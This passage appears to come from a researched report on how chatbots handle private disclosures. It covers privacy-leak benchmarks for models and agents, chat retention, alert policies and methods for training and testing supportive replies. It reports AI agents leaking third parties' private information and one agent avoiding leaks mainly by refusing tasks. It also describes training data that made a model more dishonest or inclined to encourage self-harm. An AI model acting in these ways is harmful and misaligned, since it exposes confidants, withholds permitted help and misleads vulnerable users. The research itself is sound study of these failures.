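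Ruth may also have broken Dan's confidence by telling the chatbot. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 97 scenarios in which one person's information also concerned others. More than 90% of the time, six models recognised that the information belonged to several people, but five scored below 77% when asked whether sharing it was appropriate. The right answer to that question was always no, so the test can't show whether a model would also object to a harmless message.

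### What people tell chatbots

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of disclosure in real chat logs, is now mainly of historical interest. It sampled 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats that people shared in return for free access to GPT models. More than 70% of the queries contained a detected personal identifier, such as a name or an email address, and almost 15% touched on a sensitive topic, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

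The 70% figure overstates how much people confide. The detection software counted the names of organisations and fictional characters, and it sometimes mistook computer code for web addresses. Some people may also have used WildChat for activity they didn't want linked to their own accounts. The software also missed disclosures that contain no identifier, such as "I went home to sleep and ignored the call".

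A newer study, *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026), found a much lower rate. About 8% of the 100,342 conversations it analysed contained private details. Users had shared these ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot conversations through a link, and search engines had then indexed them. Most of the 9,623 disclosures were low-risk, and location details were far more common (3,485) than health information (327). The language model that classified the conversations was 77.5% accurate when checked against experts, so these counts are approximate.

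The researchers regard 8% as a lower bound because people had created links to these conversations and presumably kept more sensitive ones to themselves. The two studies also counted different things, so the gap between 70% and 8% doesn't show that people have become more careful.

In the longest conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that people gradually stop thinking about privacy, but someone drafting a letter may also have no reason to give an address until the end.

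People disclose these things even though they doubt that their chats are private. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Although 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, 47% had used ChatGPT for health or wellness advice and about 27% for mental health support. Their average agreement that their chats would stay private was 40 on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree).

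Each person also judged 30 short scenarios in which somebody received their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied the recipient, the purpose, the topic and several other factors. People objected more when nobody had told them about the data collection or when the chats still contained identifying details. Whether the recipient was a hospital, an insurer or a technology company made no detectable difference.

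This seems to contradict contextual integrity, which holds that the recipient matters a great deal. But the participants disapproved of nearly everything. Their average appropriateness rating was 37.6 out of 100, and even collecting data without telling them lowered the rating by only about 4 points. They may have seen all the organisations as strangers. The survey didn't ask about recipients such as a mother or a walking group, where the difference would probably be much larger.

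### Tests of whether models keep secrets

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* introduced a test called ConfAIde in 2023. In its hardest part, three people in a meeting discuss a secret about a colleague, such as a health problem or a surprise party. The colleague then joins, and a model has to write a summary for everyone or a list of tasks for the colleague. GPT-4 revealed the secret 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%, even though they were instructed to protect privacy. This part used only 20 transcripts, and both models are long out of date.

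Later tests gave models much more to remember. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, created ten fictional users with an average of 147 personal facts each. Models wrote messages for these users to people such as landlords and loan officers, and the same fact could be necessary in one message and inappropriate in another. The test measured two things:

violation = share of facts revealed at least once where they should have been withheld

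completeness = average share of the necessary facts that a message included

A model that reveals nothing has no violations but writes useless messages, so evaluations need to measure both the violation rate and the share of necessary facts included. GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate, 14.8%, but included only 43.9% of the necessary facts. Qwen-3 32B included 57.6% of them, but its violation rate was 69.1%.

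Violations also accumulate with use, as unsafe replies do over a long conversation. GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and reached 25.1% when the model attempted each task five times.

The test closest to Ruth's case is *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026). In its 562 fictional workplace group chats, a model speaks for one employee and has notes about that person's private life. For example, a colleague might ask whether the employee can take on extra work, when the real reason for refusing is a chronic illness. The table shows how often two models leaked private information and how often their answers used at least one helpful detail from the notes.

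| Privacy instructions | GPT-5.5 leaks | GPT-5.5 useful | Gemini 2.5 Pro leaks | Gemini 2.5 Pro useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 82.0% | 39.1% | 74.9% |
| Mild | 26.5% | 79.9% | 27.0% | 73.8% |
| Strict | 9.3% | 65.8% | 9.2% | 65.8% |
| Step-by-step check | 12.9% | 71.9% | 17.9% | 73.7% |

Mild instructions nearly halved GPT-5.5's leaks with almost no loss of usefulness, so the trade-off between privacy and usefulness is severe only when the instructions are strict. Having Gemini check each flow of information step by step cut its leaks by more than half and barely affected its usefulness.

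Ruzzetti and colleagues also compared group chats with one-to-one replies, this time telling the models who should not receive the private information. GPT-5.5 leaked it in 14.2% of one-to-one replies and 26.7% of group replies. To find out why models leak, the researchers asked them simpler questions about the same chats, such as who was present and who already knew. The small Llama models often lost track of the people involved. GPT-5.5 and Gemini could usually answer those questions, and mostly either misjudged what was suitable for the whole group or got every question right and leaked anyway.

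The newest tests involve agents, models that read and write in applications such as email and calendars. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents everyday requests without trying to trick them, and 12 leaked private information in more than half of their scenarios. Among the agents that completed most of their tasks, the leak rate ranged from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 had a fairly low rate, but mainly because it refused tasks.

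*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 936 tasks across 11 applications. Counting only each model's lowest result, Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra in 36.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 94.4%. These rates overstate the everyday risk, because the researchers wrote instructions that tend to draw out extra detail and kept only tasks on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. The differences between kinds of information may be more useful. On average, agents leaked personal preferences 84.7% of the time but credit card details only 17.1%. They also leaked medical conditions less than general personal information, so Dan's diagnosis would be less likely to leak than his dislike of the group's leader.

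An assistant with a memory can reveal something nobody told it by combining details from separate conversations. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, describe a user who mentions an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another. A later conversation includes a directory entry showing that the code refers to counselling at a particular clinic. When the user then asks for a packing list, the assistant may mention the counselling. In tests of 288 cases like this, assistants with six different memory systems stated the hidden fact 5.9% to 13.9% of the time. All the assistants ran on a small open model that completed no more than about a fifth of the tasks, so the rates for leading assistants could be quite different.

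*Loose Lips* (2026) had pairs of agents talk to each other and found that leaks rose up to threefold as conversations lengthened from one turn to six. The more capable of its seven open models leaked more, and the paper concludes that capability and leaking go together in current systems. But Claude Opus 4.7 leaked little in Goel and Gurevych's test while completing most tasks, which is strong evidence that a capable model doesn't have to leak more.

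Post-training and the surrounding software seem to matter more than pretraining in these leaks. Public training text could explain some of them, since forum commenters seldom have to hold anything back, but most developers draw on similar web text and their agents' leak rates still varied from 14% to 98%. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks with one company's agent software and 43.6% with another's. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training on harmless data can damage a model's ability to tell which memories belong in a message.

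### Onlookers the user can't see

A conversation with a chatbot feels private, but other people may be able to open the provider's stored record of it.

Chatbot companies often keep chats longer than users expect. Under rules the companies published in 2025, OpenAI normally erases deleted and temporary chats within 30 days, but may keep them longer for legal or security reasons. Anthropic also removes deleted chats within 30 days, but can keep chats for up to five years if the user allows training on them, and for up to two years if its safety systems flag them. Google can keep Gemini chats for up to three years once human reviewers have seen them, even if the user deletes them.

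Employees or contractors at all three companies can read some conversations, for instance to investigate misuse or improve the product. Google has told Gemini users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, but few people have probably read this advice before they confide in the chatbot.

Shared links can also let strangers read a chat, because a user may send a link to one friend without realising that a search engine could find the page. After a public outcry in 2025, the companies began removing shared chats from search results, but public web archives had already saved some of them. Chats can also leak without the user doing anything. Tran and colleagues mention the chatbot provider WotNot, which accidentally exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs in 2024.

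Courts can override a company's usual rules for handling chats. In May 2025, a US judge hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have erased, including ones users had deleted. The duty to preserve new chats ended that September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations suing it 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that ChatGPT conversations lack the legal protection of conversations with a therapist or lawyer.

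Many users misunderstand the controls they have. In *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 211 UK chatbot users, only 7% had opted out of training. Many thought that deleting a chat or opting out would remove their information from a model that had already learned from it.

### What an assistant can honestly promise

A promise is honest only if the speaker can keep it and has good reason to expect to. Suppose the man who missed his father's death asks, "Can this stay between us?" The chatbot has some influence over what it writes later, but none over the provider's staff, the courts, or anyone who picks up his unlocked phone, and any of these could reveal what he said. "Your secret is safe with me" would therefore be false, even if it sounded kind.

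The chatbot should be careful even with promises about its own future messages. If it has a memory, it may write to his mother for him next month in a new conversation, and the leak rates above are too high for it to guarantee that it will keep the secret. It can make a promise about the current task, such as "I'll leave that out of this message," because he can read the draft before sending it.

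An honest reply to his question might be: "I can't promise that. Your family won't see this chat unless someone opens your account or you share it, but the company stores it, and its staff or a court could read it in some circumstances. You can tell me as much or as little as you like." Saying "nothing here is private" would also mislead him by making an unlikely event sound certain, and it might stop him from telling anyone.

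Therapists usually explain the limits of confidentiality before treatment starts, since a client can't take back what they have already said. A chatbot could do the same when a user asks about privacy or says they are about to reveal something that could get them into legal trouble. A warning before every sad remark would be unhelpful, like a hotline notice that appears every evening.

The chatbot also shouldn't promise that nobody will be alerted. A separate system may flag the conversation without passing that information to the model that writes the replies.

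### Whether a provider should alert someone

In August 2025, OpenAI said a small team reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others, and may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. It said it wasn't referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. But the next month, it said that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, it would try to contact their parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities.

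Supporters of alerts can point to the rules for therapists. In 1969, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. On this view, a company that knows a user plans to kill someone shouldn't be free to ignore it because the user confided in software.

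OpenAI banned an account in June 2025 over violent content and considered telling the Canadian police, but decided that the case didn't meet its threshold for doing so. In February 2026, the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI later said that it would have reported the account under its revised criteria. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting, but the company had information that the police lacked.

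The first argument against alerts is false alarms, which are probably an even bigger problem with planned violence than with suicide risk. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and one in 100,000 is planning serious violence. A detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 9,500 dangerous people and about a million others. Human reviewers could dismiss most of the false alarms, but they would have to read about a million people's conversations to do it.

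A mistaken alert also does much more harm than an unnecessary hotline notice. Armed police may arrive at the home of someone who is frightened, mentally ill or writing a crime novel. A therapist can judge a threat from months of meetings and ask the patient about it face to face, while a reviewer may have only a transcript and an email address. The possibility of an alert could stop people from confiding. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she had kept from her therapist, and someone like her might tell nobody if a chatbot could call the police. Supporters of alerts would answer that Rottenberg died by suicide even though she had confided in ChatGPT.

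The case for alerting someone is strongest when a user names a victim and describes a plan, a trained person has read the conversation, and someone could die if the response is delayed. It is weaker for suicidal thoughts, because there is usually still time to ask questions and help the user tell someone themselves. Alerting a contact the user chose in advance is better than sending the police unannounced, because the user has agreed to share the information with that person.

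The case for reporting is even weaker for past wrongs. The woman who took £6,000 from her mother has harmed someone who doesn't know about it, and in some US states a therapist would have to report the financial abuse of an elderly person. But a provider can't tell from a chat whether her story is true, and its staff would have to read many confessions to find the few worth reporting. The chatbot can do more good by pressing her to call the care home this week.

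## Ways to train models for private conversation

A woman who paid a bill late and a woman who took £6,000 can open with the same words but need very different replies, so a developer can't rely on a stock answer. Developers have several ways to try to change a model's behaviour more generally. Some alter the training text or the replies that training rewards. Others leave the trained model unchanged and add instructions, or adjust the numbers it computes as it writes.

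### Three versions of Therabot

The psychologist Nicholas Jacobson and the psychiatrist Michael Heinz began building Therabot, a therapy chatbot, at Dartmouth College in 2019. Their team tried training it on three kinds of text in turn, which makes its history the closest thing to a direct test of how training text affects replies to disclosures. Jacobson described all three in an interview for the podcast Depresh Mode (2025).

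The team started with posts from peer-support forums, where people had described their depression and others had replied. This was reasonable because earlier research had linked such forums to better mental health in cancer survivors. But when someone told the model they were depressed and asked what to do, Jacobson recalled, it answered with something like "I feel so depressed every day" and said it wanted its life to be over. The Daily Beast's *The Strange Nervous Rise of the Therapist Chatbot* reports nearly the same words.

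The mismatch argument predicts a different failure, in which a model that had learned to write like forum helpers would give advice as a kindly stranger might. This model instead wrote like another person making a disclosure. On a depression forum, one despairing post often follows another, so the reply was a likely continuation even though it was a terrible answer.

Next the team used psychotherapy training videos, which show trainees how to run a session. The model now replied "Mm-hm" and "Go on". Within three to five exchanges it would trace the user's problems to their mother, even though nobody had mentioned her. Only about one reply in ten was both personal and acceptable. "Mm-hm" works when a therapist is nodding across the room, but it conveys almost nothing on a screen. Therapists also made these videos for students to watch, so they are less private than they look, and their failure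 doesn't show that recordings of real therapy would fail too.

The team then wrote its own dialogues. Experts wrote both the patient's messages and the replies they wanted from Therabot, based on treatments that had worked in randomised trials, and a second expert reviewed each dialogue before it was added to the training text. About six months before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, nine in ten of Therabot's replies met the team's standard. Jacobson credits the new training text, which probably explains most of the improvement, but the underlying models were also getting better during those years.

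More than 100 people spent over 100,000 hours in total writing the dialogues. The team spent two of the first five years on safety, according to Hepburn in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*. Writing its own dialogues let the team decide how Therabot should behave in situations where public text sets a bad example. If a user writes "I love you", Therabot asks what makes them feel that way instead of saying it back.

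The team could also decide when Therabot should start to help. Jacobson said early users found it "completely unacceptable" to answer many questions about themselves and get nothing back, so Therabot turns to the user's problem early. This is only weak evidence against listening first, because he was contrasting Therabot with psychologists who may interview someone for three to six hours before treating them. Asking a couple of questions before giving any advice demands much less of the user.

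Therabot's training included public text. Heinz told Valley News (2026) that the team had trained its own model from scratch. But Jacobson, who was more specific, told Hepburn in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now* that the versions used in the team's clinical trial were adapted from two open models, Falcon and Llama 2. Other organisations had pretrained both, largely on web text. If Therabot replies well in private conversation, then a model pretrained on public text can learn to do so, though pretraining may still affect how it responds by default.

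### The 2025 trial

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested Therabot on 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They had major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly gave 106 participants access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users to chat every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

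Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported average reductions of 51% in symptoms of depression, 31% in symptoms of anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These figures cover only the people who used Therabot. People on the waiting list also improved, according to The Mental Elf's review of the trial, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. The table shows the average change on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

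| Time since the start | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | −3.50 |
| 8 weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | −3.71 |

By eight weeks, people on the waiting list had improved more than half as much as the Therabot group, but the difference between the groups was still substantial. For anxiety, it was 0.84 standard deviations at four weeks and 0.79 at eight. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

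It is harder to tell what caused the difference. Someone on a waiting list has no daily prompt, nowhere new to write about their feelings and no reason to expect to get better soon, and they know they are on a waiting list. The trial therefore shows that having Therabot was better than waiting for it, but not that the expert dialogues were responsible. An ordinary chatbot, or even a diary with reminders, might have done as well. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, a commentary on a different trial, points out that comparison with a waiting list can't separate the effect of using a chatbot at all from the effect of talking to it about personal things. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial in which the comparison group gets something to do.

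Staff also supervised Therabot, reading the messages and contacting participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an unsuitable reply, such as medical advice. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff corrected Therabot about once for every 2,000 messages it received. That rate is low, but a public version with a million users would produce many such errors, with no staff to contact the users afterwards. When the results came out, Heinz said that no generative system was ready to run unsupervised in mental health.

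A smaller trial included a group that used a general-purpose chatbot, which the Therabot trial lacked. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults to a therapy app called ChatMind, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. They told the ChatGPT group to talk to it as they would to a therapy chatbot. Compared with no chatbot, PHQ-9 depression scores fell by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT. The two chatbots didn't differ significantly on any measure, and neither had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale.

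The trial had only about 50 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest advantage for ChatMind, especially as only 39% of ChatMind users completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. No participants were in psychiatric treatment, and many may not have been very unwell. ChatMind also relied mainly on instructions to an existing model, so its result is weak evidence about Therabot's training. But if the trial had compared ChatMind only with a waiting list, ChatMind would have looked like a successful specialist treatment.

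*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* compared an AI tool with digital workbooks of static therapy material. People engaged more with the AI tool, but their anxiety and depression didn't improve significantly more overall.

### Instructions and personas

The easiest way to change a model's replies is to give it instructions before the conversation starts. These can be one line ("act as a therapist") or several pages. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, for example, describes a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 that was instructed to act as a therapist, with detailed instructions that drew on professional textbooks. A developer can also give the model a library of documents. Software then finds the passages closest in meaning to the user's message and adds them to the instructions, a technique called retrieval-augmented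 generation.

Neither technique changes the model itself. Jacobson argues that this makes them weaker than training on expert dialogues, and that a model told to act as a therapist will draw on everything online about therapists, including fictional ones who sleep with their clients. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but instructions do have a mixed record. Giving models a summary of clinical guidelines greatly improved their replies in tests by Moore and colleagues, and friend and therapist personas change how much a model endorses. But asking for less validation "when it is appropriate" made models cut it nearly everywhere or hardly anywhere, and asking GPT-3.5 for follow-up questions produced far too many.

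Instructions seem to work best for behaviour that is right in almost every conversation, such as not claiming to be human. They are much worse at teaching a model to judge when to do something. They are also easy to reverse if a change turns out badly, whereas removing a trained habit may require training the model again.

### Replies graded by clinicians

Preference training may be part of the reason that models give too much and ask too little, but the method itself only amplifies whatever its raters prefer. A common version trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each reply a score *r* that predicts the raters' choices:

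P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If reply A scores one point more than reply B, the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. Further training then makes the model more likely to produce high-scoring replies. The formula is the same for any group of raters, so a developer can replace crowd workers with clinicians without changing the rest of the method.

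Training a model takes many thousands of comparisons between replies, and paying clinicians to make them all is expensive. One solution is to have clinicians write criteria for a good reply, which an AI judge can then apply at scale. For the man who missed his father's death, they might require a reply that acknowledges what he has had to hide, asks about it, doesn't agree that he abandoned his father, and offers no advice yet. If he then asks how to tell his mother, it would be wrong to keep ruling out advice. Criteria therefore have to be written for particular points in particular conversations. *DistressBench* provides clinician-written criteria for 718 such points.

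Results on that benchmark also suggest that criteria would work, since models could usually pick the better reply once they knew which criterion it had to meet.

OpenAI's October 2025 update is the best-known use of clinicians' judgement in a mass-market chatbot. Clinicians found fewer undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm after the update, but that drop reflects all of the update's changes, so it can't show how much the clinicians' work contributed.

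Clinicians also disagree with one another. Those working with OpenAI disagreed about which replies were desirable. Five psychologists who labelled therapy transcripts for a study by the company Sword Health agreed only moderately on what the therapist was doing in each turn (0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and they were not yet judging whether it was a good idea. For turns that challenged a client's belief, agreement fell to 0.34. A reward model trained on such judgements may learn to favour the safest replies clinicians can agree on, which for a grieving man could easily be condolences and a helpline number.

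The criteria themselves also risk rewarding length, because longer replies satisfy more items on a list, as the 747-word replies of *DistressBench*'s top model suggest. Training on that score without a length penalty would probably make replies even longer. Clinicians who read one reply at a time also still can't see how the man answers.

### Choosing a move before writing the reply

The Sword Health study, by Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026), in *Move by Move*, tries to improve a model's judgement about what to do next without training it at all. The researchers worked with psychologists to define ten "moves" that a therapist can make. Six of them could produce these replies to the grieving man:

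| Move | What it does | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Seeks detail or meaning | "What do you think about when you think of the phone?" |
| Shared understanding | Reflects or validates without adding an explanation | "You've been keeping this up since March." |
| Interpretation | Offers a hypothesis | "I wonder if the story protects your mother as well as you." |
| Challenge | Tests a belief | "What would picking up have changed?" |
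| Psychoeducation | Explains something relevant | "Guilt is common after a death, even when nobody did wrong." |
| Action planning | Agrees a next step | "Could you tell one person this week?" |

In these terms, the leaflet reply is mostly psychoeducation and action planning, with some validation at the start.

Baldo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.2 real therapy transcripts up to a certain point and had them write the therapist's next turn. Another model labelled the moves in these turns, and its labels matched those of psychologists about as well as the psychologists' labels matched each other. Compared with the human therapists, the three models asked too many questions. They often kept probing after the client had said enough to move on, and they rarely explained anything.

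Shaikh and colleagues found the reverse in 2023, when models asked too few questions. The difference could come from the newer models or from the task, since their instructions told them to act as clinicians. A model playing a therapist may ask too many questions because that is the most recognisable thing therapists do. Either way, training current models simply to ask more questions could make them worse in this role.

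The models' responses also depended heavily on the human therapist whose session they were continuing. They continued a breathing exercise if the therapist had begun one, but almost never started one when they ran a whole session with a simulated patient. In whole sessions, GPT-5.6 Terra asked questions about half as often as when it continued a therapist's session, and reflected the patient's feelings about three times as often.

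The remedy was to offer each move as a tool, a function the model can call. The model had to choose a move before writing a reply that carried it out. This roughly halved the average gap between the models' mix of moves and the therapists'. GPT-5.6 Terra's gap shrank to just over a quarter of its original size, while Claude's changed least. Putting the same list of moves in the instructions had little effect, perhaps because a model can read a list and then write as usual, whereas a tool call commits it to one move.

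The gain in choosing the right move at the right time was smaller. In 63% of cases with the tools and 55% without, at least one of four attempts matched the move that most of the psychologists had seen in the real therapist's turn. A user gets only one attempt, so would probably see a match less often. Explanations and exercises remained rare, at around 1% to 2% of moves in some settings.

Baldo and colleagues note that they measured only how closely models matched therapists, not whether they helped people. Their transcripts were of spoken sessions, mainly in cognitive behavioural therapy, and some were demonstrations for training. A friend would use a different mix of moves. The method adds a step before every reply, but it is inexpensive and works on models that a developer can't retrain. It also records the aim of each reply, which would help someone reviewing a bad one.

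### Adjusting internal directions

Lu and colleagues kept Qwen from drifting into a bad persona by holding its activations within their normal range. A related method, called steering, targets a single trait, such as reassuring someone before finding out what is wrong. Researchers prompt a model to write some replies that show the trait and some that don't, and subtract one average from the other:

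*v* = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

As the model writes its next reply, researchers add the vector *v*, scaled by α, to its activations. A positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative α should weaken it.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) did this for 53 traits in two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Seventeen of the traits concerned how a clinician behaves, and a psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged seven of them desirable. Six of those seven, including empathy, humility about what one knows and repairing one's mistakes, were already strong in both models without steering, while none of the ten undesirable traits was. The seventh, an exploratory stance, wasn't a default, and the psychologist wanted it only in moderation.

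Steering therefore added little to the good traits and mostly brought out the bad ones, such as premature reassurance and too much intimacy. The useful experiment for developers would be to use a negative α to reduce premature reassurance, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test that systematically.

Their results also seem to conflict with the evidence that models validate too much. The threshold may partly explain this, since a trait counted as a default only if it scored at least 70 out of 100, and a model could reassure people too early quite often and still score below that. gpt-oss-20b graded its own replies as well as Qwen's, and only one psychologist judged which traits were desirable.

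Turning down several traits at once could cause further problems. When the researchers strengthened pairs of general traits in Qwen, such as sarcasm and optimism, both weakened noticeably in 40 of 171 pairs. Fully mapping one trait took between 3 and 13 hours on a single high-end processor, far less than the 100,000 hours of work that went into Therabot. But only someone with access to a model's internals can steer it this way, and Zeng and colleagues advise against using the method in therapy without expert review. For now, the method seems more useful for checking how easily a model could slide into a harmful style than for making the model a better listener.

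### Training on principles

All these methods face the difficulty that people confide things no developer has thought of. One response is to teach a model the reasons for good behaviour and hope it applies them to new cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports some support for this in older Claude models. A model trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas almost stopped misbehaving when tested on fictional dilemmas of its own. Training on examples that closely resembled the test also raised test scores, but didn't improve behaviour in separate audits.

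Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since a method can generalize better than the alternatives and still not well enough. Neither account covers comfort or confession, and a model that learns from ethical dilemmas not to deceive people might still not learn to wait before giving a widower advice.

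The companies' published specifications now depend on this kind of carry-over. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should support people who rely on it emotionally while helping them find other support in their lives. Users can turn off suggestions of professional help when they talk about personal struggles, if there are no signs of risk. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec included guidance to help people feel heard, and not to change the subject or pretend to know what they were going through. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five broad values, including care and human agency, and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style.

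These aims are sensible, and they suit private conversation better than a rule that every sad message gets a helpline number. But they don't settle much about what a reply should say. Asking the man about the phone and recommending a bereavement group could both count as caring. Whether a specification changes a model's behavior depends on the examples and grading that developers build from it.

Those examples can also have unintended effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* cites a case in which training data about business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. The paper's researchers automated the search for more cases and found 6,575 sets of about 150 ordinary-looking examples that pushed a small model into one of eight unwanted behaviours. When 21 machine-learning researchers tried to predict what such a set would do, they were right 63% of the time,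 compared with 50% for guessing.

One of the eight behaviours was encouraging self-harm in people who hadn't asked about it. In 14 of the test's 80 messages, the user feels guilty or wants to be punished. The main results combine all 80, so they can't show whether guilty users are at more risk than lonely or overwhelmed ones. The effects were often modest, and the researchers were looking for harmful behaviour, so the results don't indicate how often a developer would encounter it by accident.

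The search could not use examples that taught a model to validate whatever the user feels, because they were too easy a route to encouraging self-harm. An early version of another test, about drink-driving, gave high scores to any model that reassured people about everything. So a developer who wants a warmer model shouldn't train it only on conversations where warmth and agreement go together. The training data should also include examples like that of the woman with the £6,000, where the right reply is kind about her feelings and firm about the money.

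### Training on real private chats

The most realistic training text would be real private conversations. Experts who invent a patient tend to write one who explains the problem in order and responds to good technique. A real person may spend 20 messages on the hospital's parking charges before mentioning that he wasn't there when his father died, or may never mention it.

The Therabot trial produced about 26,000 messages from people in distress, and the team hasn't trained on them. Heinz told Valley News that doing so would require every participant's consent, and that "it's not enough to just remove names", because someone reading the conversations could probably still work out who the people were. The participants' consent wouldn't cover the husbands, mothers and colleagues they talked about.

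A model trained on private conversations may memorise and repeat them. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2021) got GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training text word for word, including people's contact details. Some had appeared in only one document. Developers can reduce the risk by removing duplicates from the training text or adding random noise during training, but noise also makes it harder for a model to learn from rare examples, such as unusual confessions.

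A developer could pay volunteers to talk about a real problem with a trained listener, and train only on those conversations. This solves most of the consent problem, but people who know that a company will study what they say may well leave out private details they would tell a listener they had chosen. Experts can include such details in dialogues they write, but they have to guess how people would talk about them. The best available compromise is probably to train mostly on written dialogues and use a small number of volunteered conversations to find out where the writers guessed wrong.

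## Ways to test how models behave in private conversation

To find out whether a new training method worked, a researcher and any raters who judge the replies have to read what the model wrote to people who were confiding in it, so those conversations are no longer private. If the researcher asks permission first, people know that someone will read what they write and may leave out things they have never told anyone.

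Many researchers avoid the first problem by using disclosures that are already public. *CRADLE Bench* (2025), which tests whether models can detect a mental-health crisis, takes its posts from Reddit communities such as r/SuicideWatch and r/domesticviolence because people write candid first-person accounts there. *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of chatbots and delusional language, also uses Reddit posts. But the posters were addressing strangers. If a model replies to a forum post the way people reply on forums, its reply may be appropriate, but it is poor evidence of what the model would write to someone confiding in private.

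### Endorsement that lay readers miss

The study by Chi and colleagues shares this weakness, but it measures the replies unusually carefully. GPT-5.6 Luna answered all 2,991 venting and advice posts under three conditions: by default, as a friend and as a therapist. The researchers left out posts containing words like "vent" or "advice", so the model had to work out what the writer wanted without those cues.

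Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, checked every reply for nine behaviours and rated the strength of any they found. Factor analysis sorted the behaviours into three groups. The last two columns show, in standard deviations, how far each persona moved the replies from the default.

| Factor | Behaviours | Share of replies with each behaviour | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
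| Soothe | Validating feelings, calming, affirming the person's worth | 80–93% | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframe | Offering another interpretation, explaining the reaction, disputing blame | 68–85% | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorse | Agreeing about causes or motives, agreeing about blame, raising the emotional intensity | 19–40% | +0.21 | −0.10 |

The therapist persona seems to give more comfort because its replies are longer. With length held constant, the two personas no longer differed reliably on Soothe, while the gap between them on Endorse widened to 0.43. Posts from the venting forums drew more soothing and endorsement than posts asking for advice, and the friend persona's extra endorsement was larger for venting posts.

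Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement is sometimes appropriate, so a reply with a high Endorse score isn't necessarily bad. If the man who missed his father's death calls himself a coward and the model agrees, the reply counts as endorsement, while "You did nothing wrong" counts as reframing. Agreeing with the woman who blames herself for taking £6,000 also counts as endorsement, but in her case the model is right. The scores describe what a reply does, and someone still has to decide whether it suits the case.

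To check the scores, two raters with clinical training read 60 of the replies. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on soothing and 0.69 on reframing, but only 0.40 on endorsement. Another 94 US adults without clinical training each read one post and its three replies. The majority vote of these lay raters identified 60% of the endorsements that both clinical raters had found, and agreed with the clinical raters on 86% of the replies where both had found no endorsement.

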